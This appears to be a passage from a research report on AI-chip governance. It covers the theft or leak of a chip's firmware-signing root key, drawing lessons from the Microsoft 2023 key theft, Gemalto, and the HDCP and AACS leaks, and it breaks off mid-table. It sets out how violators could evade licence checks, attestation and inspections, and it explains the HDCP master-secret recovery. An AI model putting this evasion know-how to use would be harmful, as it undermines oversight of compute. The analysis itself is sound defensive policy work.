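The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens. The group read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped rotating these keys that year after an outage linked to manual rotation. A separate flaw made the forged tokens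 work on government and business accounts too.

The first known use of the stolen key was on 15 May 2023, but there may have been earlier ones, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. A month later, on 15 June, the State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes, and it told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft realized on 26 June that someone else was signing with its key. Nobody has established when the key was stolen. Microsoft suspects a 2021 break-in but has no direct evidence; if it is right, the theft would have gone unnoticed for about two years. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, and nine months later it still did not know which was right.

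The group behaved much as Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict for a key that the victim could revoke. It could open almost any mailbox in the service, yet Microsoft believes it chose its targets selectively and weighed what it could learn against the risk of detection. By the end of June Microsoft had revoked the key, and the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back in. Revocation also exposed the thieves, because Microsoft no longer signed anything with that key, so any signature made with it had to come from them.

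Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, learned of a reported theft of keys only from journalists. A SIM maker burns a secret key into each card and gives the phone network a copy. On older networks, anyone else with a copy can decrypt the phone's calls. On 19 February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence services had intercepted these keys on their way from card makers to networks. In trials from December 2009 to March 2010, the agencies obtained 85,000 keys in one two-week period by searching six email accounts. When The Intercept first asked Gemalto about the break-in, the company's security team found no trace of it.

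Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) concluded that an operation had probably taken place, but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. Its staff had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010 but could not identify the culprits. The company said the intruders reached only office networks, where it did not store SIM keys. It also said it had never supplied the Somali network from which the agencies reportedly took 300,000 keys. The scale of the theft is still disputed, but on either account the operation stayed secret for about five years, and the company's own monitoring did not reveal what it was.

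A chip's root key is a signing key, but a thief could use it almost as quietly as the agencies used the SIM keys. Microsoft's servers received the forged tokens, so the State Department could find something odd in the logs. With accelerators, the violator's own chips check the forged signature in a building the violator controls, so the authority has nothing to examine unless it requests attestation or visits. An authority should therefore expect discovery to take years, as it did with the SIM keys.

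### Whether silent theft is worse

Discovering a theft helps an authority less when the stolen key is fused. If the key is revocable, the authority can end the thief's access once it knows about the theft, but if the key is fused, it can only begin a response outside the chip. This weakens the argument that silent theft is worse than public leakage because an authority cannot respond to a loss it does not know about.

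Suppose a silent theft goes unnoticed for *D* years, the response takes another *R* years to work, and the thief does harm at a steady rate *h* throughout. The total harm is *h*(*D* + *R*). The authority learns of a public leak at once, so if the leak does harm at a steady rate *H*, the total is *HR*. If *D* and *R* are both two years, the silent theft is worse unless the leak does at least twice as much harm per year. If no response ever works, the harm continues in both cases until the chips are obsolete, so the delay in detection makes no difference and the case with the higher annual rate does more harm.

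Whether silent theft or public leakage is worse depends on who can cheat. A thief skilled enough to take a well-guarded key is probably a state or works for one, and is more likely than most to own many chips. But leakage gives the key to everyone, including companies and governments that have large clusters and a motive to cheat but could not have stolen it. Leakage looks worse to me for export controls, where the likely violators are smugglers' customers with modest skills. In an agreement between a few powerful states, silent theft is the greater worry, because each state may be able to steal the key for itself and leakage would therefore add fewer dangerous users.

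Silent theft also creates false confidence. One state could train a forbidden model while the others kept to the limits because they trusted the chips' reports. The danger grows with how much the others rely on those reports. If they also inspect data centers and monitor electricity use, the thief has to evade those checks too. With public leakage, the danger is instead that states still complying will suspect each other and give up restraint. O'Gara and colleagues describe this dynamic in general terms, noting that parties who suspect their competitors of breaking the rules may race ahead to avoid falling behind.

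Silent theft is usually worse for honest owners than a public leak. A leak exposes them to more attackers, but they also learn that they need to install a second key and examine their firmware. After a silent theft, they have no reason to do either.

### How an authority could discover a theft

One way to catch false signatures is to publish every genuine one. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes such a system for Debian, a version of Linux. A log server records each release in a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of all entries into one, so that changing an old entry changes the combined fingerprint. The installer checks that a release is in the log, and a separate monitor checks the log for irregularities, such as a version number that fails to increase. A thief with the signing key would have to either put a false release in the log, where the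 monitor could detect it, or leave it out and have the installer reject it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) adds a further check, in which outsiders rebuild the program from its published source code and compare fingerprints.

This works because the installer refuses software that is not in the log. The startup code on a typical accelerator checks only the signature, so an owner who wants to run altered firmware can skip the log. A log therefore protects honest owners from a thief who sends them hostile firmware, but does not stop a dishonest owner. *Contour* (2017), a stricter design for ordinary software, points out that a malicious update could disable the mechanism by which devices compare their views of a log. It uses the Bitcoin blockchain as the record and prevents the device from installing unlogged software. A chipmaker could build a similar requirement into the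 read-only startup code of a new generation of chips, so that a thief would need to defeat the log as well as steal the signing key.

Even on existing chips, a log gives inspectors a complete list of genuine firmware. They can choose chips at random, obtain attestation reports or read the memory on the board, and compare the results with the list. A validly signed file missing from the list proves that someone has misused the key, even if nobody knows how. The chance of finding such a file depends on how many chips have been altered and how many are sampled.

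Owners might still switch firmware between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests unpredictable requests for reports, a secure counter that registers any change of firmware, and electricity meters outside the chip. The counter helps only if the stolen key gives no control over it. A thief who ran the altered firmware only on smuggled chips could avoid both the log and the sampling.

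### Whether to announce a theft

An authority that finds a falsely signed file has some reason to keep quiet at first. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that defenders try to hide what they have detected, because an intruder who knows of the detection will change methods. The authority could use the time to find out who else is running the file and visit suspected sites before anyone restores the official firmware. A thief who learned of the discovery might also publish the key to spread suspicion more widely.

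The authority has less reason to keep a stolen root key secret than a software company has to keep an ordinary flaw secret. A software company delays its announcement until it has a patch ready, but no patch can remove a stolen root key. Announcing the theft also doesn't help other would-be violators much, because it doesn't reveal the key. (A mathematical weakness is different, since researchers who learn that an algorithm is breakable have a better idea of where to look.) While the authority stays silent, honest owners remain exposed, and governments keep making decisions based on reports the authority knows are unsafe. If the authority belongs to one of those governments, the others may later suspect that government of exploiting the delay.

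Microsoft announced the intrusion on 11 July 2023, about two weeks after it understood what had happened. Its later statements did more damage. On 6 September it said the thieves had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board objected that customers had relied on the statement to judge their own risk. It considered the loss of a key much more serious when the cause is unknown, because the victim cannot tell whether the way in is still open.

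A chipmaker would face the same temptation to offer a reassuring explanation early, and protecting its sales would give it a further reason to do so. The manufacturer alone should therefore not decide whether to announce a theft. A workable rule would require whoever discovers a theft to tell the other parties to the regime immediately and in confidence, and to tell the public within a fixed period of a few weeks. The delay would leave time for surprise inspections before the announcement. Disclosure would reduce confidence in the regime, though probably less than if a concealed theft came out later.

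If the authority only suspects a theft, it can warn the other parties privately and increase inspections without declaring the key lost. These steps do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and waiting for certainty could take years. Gemalto's staff saw the intrusions in 2010 but had no explanation for them until 2015.

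## What happened to HDCP and AACS after their keys leaked

The film industry provides the closest thing to a completed experiment in losing a root key. It put secret keys into players and televisions, lost control of some of those keys, and then had to deal with the equipment it had already sold. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts the films on Blu-ray discs and did the same for HD DVD, a defunct rival format.

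HDCP is the closer match for a fused root key because its leak exposed the secret behind every device key. The keys leaked from AACS belonged to particular players, and its designers had provided a way to shut those players out of later discs.

### One secret behind every HDCP device

HDCP is meant to stop anyone recording video from the cable and to let each device check that the other has a licence. Digital Content Protection, an Intel subsidiary, issues the keys. The designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which ruled out the usual public-key methods, so they devised their own. In 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues) explained why this method would fail.

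The authority has a secret table *S*, with 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers. Each device A has a public vector *v*<sub>A</sub>, a list of 40 digits of which twenty are ones and twenty are zeros. The authority uses the table to compute a private vector of 40 numbers for the device:

*u*<sub>A</sub> = *S* *v*<sub>A</sub>

When devices A and B connect, they exchange public vectors. A adds up the twenty of its private numbers at the positions where *v*<sub>B</sub> has a one, and B does the same with *v*<sub>A</sub>. The table is symmetric, so both get the same total, which they use as their shared secret. A device with made-up private numbers would get a different total, and the connection would fail.

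A version with two numbers instead of forty shows the weakness. If the rows of *S* are (3, 5) and (5, 2), device A, with the public vector (1, 0), receives the private vector (3, 5), and device B, with (0, 1), receives (5, 2). Each computes a shared secret of 5. The two private vectors are the columns of *S*, so anyone who extracts both has the whole table.

In the real scheme, an attacker needs 40 private vectors whose public vectors are different enough. A random set of 40 devices meets this condition about 30% of the time, and a set of 50 almost always contains a suitable 40. A desktop computer can then work out *S* in a few seconds. Crosby and colleagues suggested taking the keys from 40 software players or breaking open 40 devices. An attacker could also become a licensed manufacturer and buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

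HDCP had a revocation list, and transmitting devices had to refuse any receiver whose public vector was on it. The list could not stop someone who had *S*, because they could generate new keys that weren't on it. Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning the scheme. They also mentioned that another researcher, Niels Ferguson, had found weaknesses but had not published them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against circumventing copy protection.

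The warning had little effect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (Princeton CITP, 2006) that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP much as it had planned to five years earlier. Every device sold in the meantime increased the number a leak would affect.

### Intel's verdict and Felten's

In September 2010 someone posted the table online and announced it on Twitter. Three days later Intel confirmed that it was genuine and could generate working device keys. According to TechSpot, Intel did not know who had posted it or how they had obtained it. Either the attack described in 2001 or a theft from the authority would explain the leak.

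Intel still expected HDCP to be effective, noting that several hundred licensees would go on using it and that Intel could use the DMCA against anyone who sold a circumvention device. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Dark Reading that Intel did not believe anyone could exploit the key in software alone (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a news report that likewise said defeating HDCP would require custom hardware, perhaps from black-market manufacturers in China, whereas a program had been enough to defeat the protection on DVDs.

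Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he explained that after the leak an eavesdropper could calculate both devices' private keys from the public vectors they exchanged, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that licensed ones would accept. But he expected mainstream manufacturers to keep taking licences, because HDCP had always been more a tool for shaping the electronics market than a security system.

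Intel and Felten therefore made nearly the same forecast, but they disagreed about what it means for a protection scheme to be effective. Intel was thinking of the licensees and the legal remedies, neither of which depended on the secret, while Felten was asking what the cryptography could still prevent.

### How AACS excludes a leaked key

Film studios and technology companies, including Warner Bros., Disney, Sony and Intel, founded the licensing body AACS LA. Its specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), describes a more resilient design than HDCP's. Every player receives a set of secret device keys when it is manufactured. Every disc carries a Media Key Block, which contains several encrypted copies of the key that unlocks the film. A player can play the disc if its device keys can decrypt one of these copies.

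The authority arranges the players as the leaves of a tree, with a key at every branching point and every leaf. A player can derive all the keys in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the root. To exclude one player, the authority adds an entry to the disc containing the disc's key encrypted under that player's leaf key, which every player except that one can derive. Encrypting under a key higher in the tree excludes every player on the branch below it. If the excluded players are scattered, the authority adds entries based on smaller trees, and needs 1.28 entries per excluded player on average. The tree has room for about two billion players.

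Under AACS, the authority can exclude a player without touching it, because all the changes are on new discs. An owner therefore can't avoid exclusion by blocking updates. But the specification allows several players to share one set of keys, and excluding that set cuts off honest owners until the manufacturer gives them new keys. Anyone with the leaked keys can also still decrypt discs already sold.

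AACS also has a root key. Each device stores AACS LA's public key, protected against alteration, and uses it to check the signature on the Media Key Block. The 2007 leaks involved players' secrets and keys derived from them. These keys were less important than the root key, and revocation still worked after they leaked, so the leaks are an easier case than the compromise of a fused root key.

### The leaks of 2007

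The first keys to leak, from about the end of 2006, were title keys, each of which opens one film. In February 2007 an internet forum member using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key, which a player calculates from its device keys on the way to unlocking a disc. Princeton CITP explained that month that this key could open every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market because of a quirk in how the keys for existing discs had been chosen. It should otherwise have had limited value. Within about two weeks, a player's keys were online too.

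Under its licence, AACS LA had to give manufacturers ninety days' notice before excluding their keys, so that they could update their products. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops in late May. Days earlier, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program AnyDVD to open them. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and held it back until AACS LA had excluded all the others. AACS LA could identify the new key by examining AnyDVD, but it then had to wait another ninety days before excluding it.

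The outcome of this contest depends mainly on how quickly attackers can extract keys and how quickly the authority can revoke them. In Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*, Felten guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from a new version of a software player. Suppose they always take three weeks and the authority always takes ninety days to revoke the extracted keys. New discs are then secure for 21 days in every 111, or about 19% of the time, and even those discs become vulnerable when the attackers get their next key. If the attackers always have a key in reserve, new discs are never secure.

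The authority may sometimes do better not to exclude a player whose keys have leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) considers an attacker who keeps a player's keys secret and uses them to publish title keys for a few films a week. If the authority excludes the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep its keys secret and may publish them, opening every older disc. The authority should therefore exclude the player only if protecting future discs is worth more than protecting older ones. An attacker who understands this can release title keys just slowly enough that the authority would not act.

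The authority for an AI chip could face a similar choice if its licence-signing key were stolen. If the thief is selling a few licences at a time, a response that makes the key less useful might prompt the thief to publish it. But if the few buyers are the chip owners the authority most wants to stop, it has less reason to hold back than AACS LA did.

AACS LA also sent websites letters demanding that they remove the processing key. It argued that publishing the key amounted to trafficking in a circumvention device under the DMCA. Thousands of people responded by posting the key on their own sites. EFF, an American digital-rights group, recounted in May 2007 that the key had ended up on hundreds of thousands of sites, on several T-shirts and in a song, and that the news site Digg had gone down temporarily.

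In Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), Felten argued that trying to suppress the leaked key was futile. AACS was meant to stop people sharing films, which were files of more than a gigabyte, and if the authority could not do that, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing sixteen bytes. The private half of an elliptic-curve signing key is only a few dozen bytes long, so an authority that tried to suppress a leaked root key would fail in the same way. The attempt would also alert owners who had not heard of the leak.

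### New versions, old equipment and lawsuits

Digital Content Protection later released a new protocol, HDCP 2, whose version 2.2 uses standard modern encryption and can carry ultra-high-definition video. Many people still had screens that could not accept the new version. The Chinese company LegendSky sold a line of converters called HDFury that let them watch protected video on those screens.

Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky on the last day of 2015. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) alleged that LegendSky's devices removed HDCP's encryption and exposed the video to copying. LegendSky replied that its products only converted the signal to an older version of HDCP, which it believed the DMCA allowed. If that version relied on the secret published in 2010, the conversion left the video with almost no protection. Even if the cryptography of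 version 2.2 was sound, it did little to protect the video once a device had passed it on under the older version.

The parties settled in 2016. According to TechRaptor, LegendSky withdrew several converters for analogue screens, but the 4K devices that had led to the lawsuit stayed on sale. Another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling similar devices, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). Digital Content Protection and Warner had also sued an American retailer, Freedom USA, about two years after the leak. Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* presumed that Freedom USA's products used the master key, but it is unclear how many circumvention devices relied on it.

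AACS LA's opponents were hard to shut down. SlySoft stayed in business until February 2016, almost nine years after it cracked the updated discs, and closed only days after AACS LA asked the US government to intervene. A successor, RedFox, continued AnyDVD until RedFox went offline in June 2024, according to AlternativeTo's *RedFox's sudden disappearance sparks fears of AnyStream and AnyDVD shutdown*.

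AACS LA sued the maker of a rival program, DVDFab, in 2014 and won an injunction, but the company kept reaching American customers through foreign intermediaries. In *Advanced Access Content Sys. Licensing Adm'r, LLC v. Tao* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a broader order that also bound foreign domain registries and payment companies once they had notice of it. AACS LA continued to license the original system, along with AACS2, a separate technology for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs.

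### What the leaks did to copying

The evidence on actual copying is indirect. Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection* (2016) reported that pirated 4K copies of Amazon and Netflix streams appeared in November 2015. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* reported that the first of the new HDFury devices had left China a few days earlier. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Neither event shows how many people copied a film they would otherwise have paid for.

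The closure of SlySoft is more informative about AACS. Members of several well-known pirate groups told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Groups Fear Release Delays After AnyDVD Shutdown*, that the closure could delay future Blu-ray copies by months. They might have been wrong, but experienced copiers wouldn't have worried about this if the 2007 leaks had permanently broken AACS. They still depended on a company that kept up with new discs. CIO's *Blu-ray cracking software makers are giving up* noted that copying some discs required access to SlySoft's online database, which could go offline at any time.

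Revocation had thus made copying depend on a continuing service, which a lawsuit or government pressure can shut down. Anyone can generate new keys from HDCP's published secret indefinitely, without such a service. A leaked firmware-signing key could likewise be used without one, but a thief who sells operating licences one at a time is running a service that investigators may be able to find and stop.

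### Survival as security and survival as an institution

A protection scheme can lose its security, so that people without permission can do what it forbids, and still survive as an institution if companies take licences, contracts require it and courts punish circumvention. The first version of HDCP had lost its security by 2010, yet Digital Content Protection had more than 550 licensees in 2015. AACS kept both its security and its institutional role to some degree, although its security was intermittent.

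HDCP's licensing system survived the leak because manufacturers' reasons for taking a licence did not depend on the master key staying secret. Warner requires HDCP in many of the licences it grants to video services. A television that cannot show those services' films is hard to sell, so manufacturers take an HDCP licence and accept its conditions. They have brands and shops to protect, and would gain little by using a stolen key to avoid the fees. American law also supports the arrangement. Hudson Institute's *EFF Dealt Another Blow in Attempt to Strike Down Section 1201* reports that a court rejected a constitutional challenge to the law's anti-circumvention rules in a case centred on HDCP.

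The licensing system may still need some security in the long run. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. argued that circumvention devices lowered HDCP's value and put future licensing at risk. They were seeking compensation, so they had an incentive to exaggerate the damage, but studios would have little reason to pay for a scheme that everybody could bypass.

A regime for AI chips could survive in the same misleading way. Chipmakers might keep shipping the licence check, and every large cloud company might keep applying for licences because its export permissions depended on it. The authority could truthfully report almost complete participation while a few determined violators ran altered firmware. The regime would still be useful for governing the companies that comply and helping inspectors track their chips, but the participation rate would not show whether the owners with the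 most reason to cheat were complying.

### How far the comparison extends to AI chips

The three kinds of lost key leave a violator with different amounts still to do.

| Lost key | What it gives the holder | Can new keys shut the holder out? | What else a violator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP master secret | Valid keys for any number of devices | Only if no device converts video to the old version | Hardware that connects to the cable |
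| An AACS player's keys | Every film that player can open | Yes, on later discs | A disc and a program |
| An accelerator's firmware-signing root | Firmware that a whole chip generation accepts | Only on newly made chips | Accelerators, in the thousands for a leading model |

One person who copies a film can share it with everybody, so the studios have to stop every capable copier. Unlocked computing power does not spread this way, and few companies or governments have enough accelerators to train a leading model. The authority overseeing AI chips therefore has far fewer actors to watch, which makes the film industry's failure to prevent copying a poor guide to how chip controls would fare. This advantage ends once a model is trained, because the finished model is a file that people can copy as easily as a film.

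Authorities had something to seize in the HDCP cases because circumvention required a box that somebody had to make, ship and sell. An owner who wants to escape chip governance already has the hardware and needs only a file, so lawsuits against distributors would resemble the attempt to suppress the AACS number more than the case against Ace Deal. An authority would do better to pursue the users, because a data center is much harder to move than a website and a company with customers in the regulating country has a lot to lose. The DVDFab case suggests that pressure on payment companies and other intermediaries can extend a court's reach abroad. None of this would stop a government that chose to break the rules on its own territory.

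Film studios can tolerate many failures of copy protection, because a pirated film costs its studio only some sales and the studio can keep releasing new ones. Export controls can also tolerate some failures, because a few hundred unlocked chips do much less harm than a few hundred thousand. But if an agreement forbids training models above a certain capability, a single violation might do the harm the whole agreement was meant to prevent, even if everyone else complied. Intel's standard of effectiveness might suit an export regime but would be much too weak for such an agreement.

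Honest users had little reason to defend HDCP. Felten wrote that its main practical effect was to give people's electronics one more way of failing to work with their televisions. TechRaptor reported that even licensees such as Netflix and Disney had bought HDFury converters for legitimate purposes. Honest owners of accelerators have better reasons to keep signature checks, which protect them from hostile firmware. This helps secure boot and attestation but not operating licences, which only let owners use chips they have already paid for. An authority that bundled licences with these protections would give owners some reason to install its updates. HDCP's history suggests that the authority could also rely on commercial pressure, since manufacturers accepted HDCP to get access to films even though their customers disliked it.

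The biggest disadvantage of AI chips compared with AACS is in protecting new material. The studios controlled a steady supply of films that owners wanted, and could put new keys on each disc. An accelerator runs its owner's code on its owner's data, so the authority has nothing comparable to withhold from a chip once its licence check has failed. Model developers could do some of what the studios did by releasing encrypted models that run only on chips with trustworthy attestation. This would keep their models off altered chips, but it wouldn't affect owners who train their own models.

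The authority's equivalent of a new disc is a new chip with a different root key. The HDFury converters show how old equipment can undermine that protection. If new accelerators accept certificates from an ungoverned generation when connecting to other chips, altered chips can join the clusters that the connection limits were meant to restrict. A new generation should therefore reject the old one's certificates, even though honest owners of old chips will want the two generations to work together.

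## How long an ungoverned chip generation matters

A new root key protects only the chips that carry it. After those chips begin shipping, the ungoverned generation remains in data centers. An ungoverned chip matters until it breaks, costs more to run than it earns, or no longer affects what the regime is meant to control. These can happen years apart, and the timing of the third depends on the regime's purpose.

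### Until the chip fails

Accelerators last a long time. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s, a design they date to 2018, entirely from second-hand parts. They ran it for a year, and it served current language models, including LLaMA-70B. Used GPUs can fail more often than new ones, so the team stress-tested the chips, rejected the weak ones, and installed 10% more than it needed. Because the cluster used only chips that passed, the whole generation has probably aged somewhat worse than that allowance suggests.

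Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's Volta chips, the generation that includes the V100, peaked in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024 it had fallen by only about a quarter. An owner who cannot buy new chips has a strong incentive to keep a larger share of their capacity running, by repairing old machines and stripping dead ones for parts.

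### Until running it no longer pays

Companies usually retire accelerators well before they break. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from shipment to retirement at about three years, in line with warranty periods. Many owners nevertheless depreciate their chips over five or six years.

In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that demand for used chips could not justify such long schedules. Nvidia releases a better design roughly every year, and there are too few buyers for all the older chips that large data centers discard. A data center with a limited electricity supply can also earn several times as much per kilowatt from new chips. An H100 that still works is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than it earns.

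Rents then rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some new contracts run through 2028, when the oldest H100s will be six years old. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals, so it has an interest in a lively market. It also attributes the rise to a shortage, in which demand for running models had soared and expensive memory had delayed new servers. The argument about electricity could still prove right once new chips are plentiful. Until then, a six-year working life for an H100 looks realistic, and an authority should not count on the market to push an ungoverned generation out of use within three years.

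Resale prices fall much faster than the chips wear out. A V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 in March 2026, if bought in bulk. Its successor, the A100, went from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to these prices, in which a V100 falls to a tenth of its launch price after 5.7 years and an A100 after 6.2. The DumpsterCluster would have cost about $22,000 to build in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a system with eight of Nvidia's much newer B200s.

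Counting only the price of the GPUs makes old chips look like a better bargain than they are. By that measure, the V100s running LLaMA-70B produced 0.20 tokens (fragments of text) per second per dollar, against 0.06 for the B200 system, whose price also covers servers and networking. Adding those costs for the V100s reduces their figure to about 0.07, and they also use far more electricity per token. Cao and colleagues conclude that such a cluster makes economic sense only where power is cheap.

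A chip's economic life describes only how honest owners will behave, because someone who wants to train a forbidden model does not need the chips to make a profit. The end of that life may even help violators, since it puts large batches of working accelerators on the second-hand market at low prices. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records, which leaves investigators without the financial and shipping trails they would normally follow. Chips that have passed through several small dealers could be almost as hard to find.

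### Until leading developers stop using it

Epoch AI has measured how long developers keep using a chip design for their largest models. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when its developers published it. A design's frontier lifespan runs from the chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. Epoch left out consumer graphics cards. It also left out any design that had trained a frontier model within the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. (Among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same chip were shorter than that.)

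The five designs from the V100 onwards that met these conditions had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. The newer group is the better guide to the future because its designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones.

Five designs are a small sample, and there are errors in both directions. Developers publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Epoch could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, although only nine of these could have changed the result. More seriously, the sample excludes designs still in use, so it would omit even a chip that was still training frontier models after five years. The excluded designs may turn out to last longest.

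The definition also limits how well the study applies to a compromised key. A design drops out when ten models trained on other chips have used more computing power, usually because developers have bought better chips. The old chips still work as well as before, and a developer who could not buy better ones would keep using them. Among the wider set of notable models that Epoch tracks, one design remained in use for 6.5 years.

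Petrie and Aarne give a similar figure, estimating that an old chip generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. They were estimating how soon chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposed set of governance functions, could displace chips without them. Adding their estimate of one to four years for design gave a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, though an authority that only needs to fuse a different key could skip most of the design time.

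Petrie and Aarne's estimate is probably not independent evidence, because they took it from Epoch's work. Its two ends are the same as the median frontier lifespans that Epoch found for all chip designs (2.7 years) and for the newer ones (3.9 years). But Petrie and Aarne count from the launch of a chip's successor, not from the chip's own release. Epoch's capacity figures give some support to this later start. Volta still supplied 11% of Nvidia's total computing power about 2.7 years after its successor, Ampere, entered the data, and 4% after about 3.9 years.

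### How fast the affected share shrinks

The old generation's share falls quickly because total computing power is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total stock has recently grown faster than sales, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that of sales. Another Epoch analysis, from November 2026, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, so 2.5 is a reasonable figure for a projection.

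Suppose that on the day of the compromise every accelerator in the world trusts the stolen key, that every chip sold afterwards carries a sound one, and that nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years the affected share of the total is

1 / 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>

which is 40% after one year, 16% after two, about 6% after three and 2.6% after four. A more general version is

*share* = [*a* + *u*(*G* − 1)] / *G*

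where *a* is the affected share at the start, *u* is the fraction of new capacity that still trusts the old key, and *G* is how many times larger the total has become. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Except where it says otherwise, *a* is 1 and *u* is 0.

| Case | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.6% |
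| Capacity grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Capacity grows 1.5 times a year | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly growth slows from 2.5 times to 2, 1.6 and then 1.3 | 40% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Growth of 2.5, but a tenth of new capacity trusts the old key | 46% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Growth of 2.5, but sound chips arrive a year late | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

The growth rate of 3.3 is Epoch AI's estimate for 2022 to the beginning of 2026. A slowdown seems at least as likely as a return to that pace. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, although the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between Nvidia's generations. Petrie and Aarne point out that exponential growth may not last beyond 2030, because AI chips would begin to use a significant part of the world's electricity.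 If capacity stopped growing and owners kept their old chips, the affected share would not fall.

The assumption that every chip trusts the same key is too pessimistic. Nvidia makes the chips behind a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a single key need not cover all of those. If the affected chips began at 60% of the total, each figure in the first row would be three fifths as large, and their share would be below 10% within two years. Retiring chips would also lower the share slightly. If owners scrapped a quarter of the affected chips over four years while the total still grew 2.5 times a year, the final figure would be 1.9% instead of 2.6%.

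Delay does much more harm. If the manufacturer needs a year to begin fusing an uncompromised key, or nobody discovers the theft for a year, all the chips sold in that year join the ungoverned generation. The last row of the table shows the share falling a year late, but not that the ungoverned generation is two and a half times as large. The extra chips will remain for as long as the others.

The simple calculation agrees fairly well with what happened to Volta. In Epoch's data, Volta fell from 95% of Nvidia's total computing power in the third quarter of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, while the total grew about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, a generation that made up the whole stock in 2020 and lost no chips would have fallen to about 3%.

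### How few chips a fixed danger needs

Volta's share fell because Nvidia sold newer chips to other buyers. Volta's actual capacity fell by only about a fifth between those two dates, so anyone who needed a tenth of all Volta chips in 2020 could still have found that many in 2024, probably at a much lower price.

The same will be true of the H100. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (a close relative) by the end of 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, so all the chips sold by the end of 2024, including these, made up at most about a third of total capacity a year later. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and even 100,000 is less than 3% of the 3.6 million. Large companies with reputations to protect hold most of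 these chips, but a small leakage would be enough to train a frontier model.

Meanwhile, better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *p* each year, and a dangerous model would take *N* old chips to train today, then after *t* years it takes

*N* / *p*<sup>*t*</sup>

of the same chips running for the same length of time. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that *p* is around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

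The table starts from a model that would take 100,000 old chips today. The last two columns are for an evader who can gather 10,000 chips from the ungoverned generation but could have obtained only 100 uncontrolled chips if the key had stayed safe.

| Requirement falls each year by a factor of | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | 10,000 chips are enough after | 100 chips are enough after |
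|---|---|---|---|---|---|
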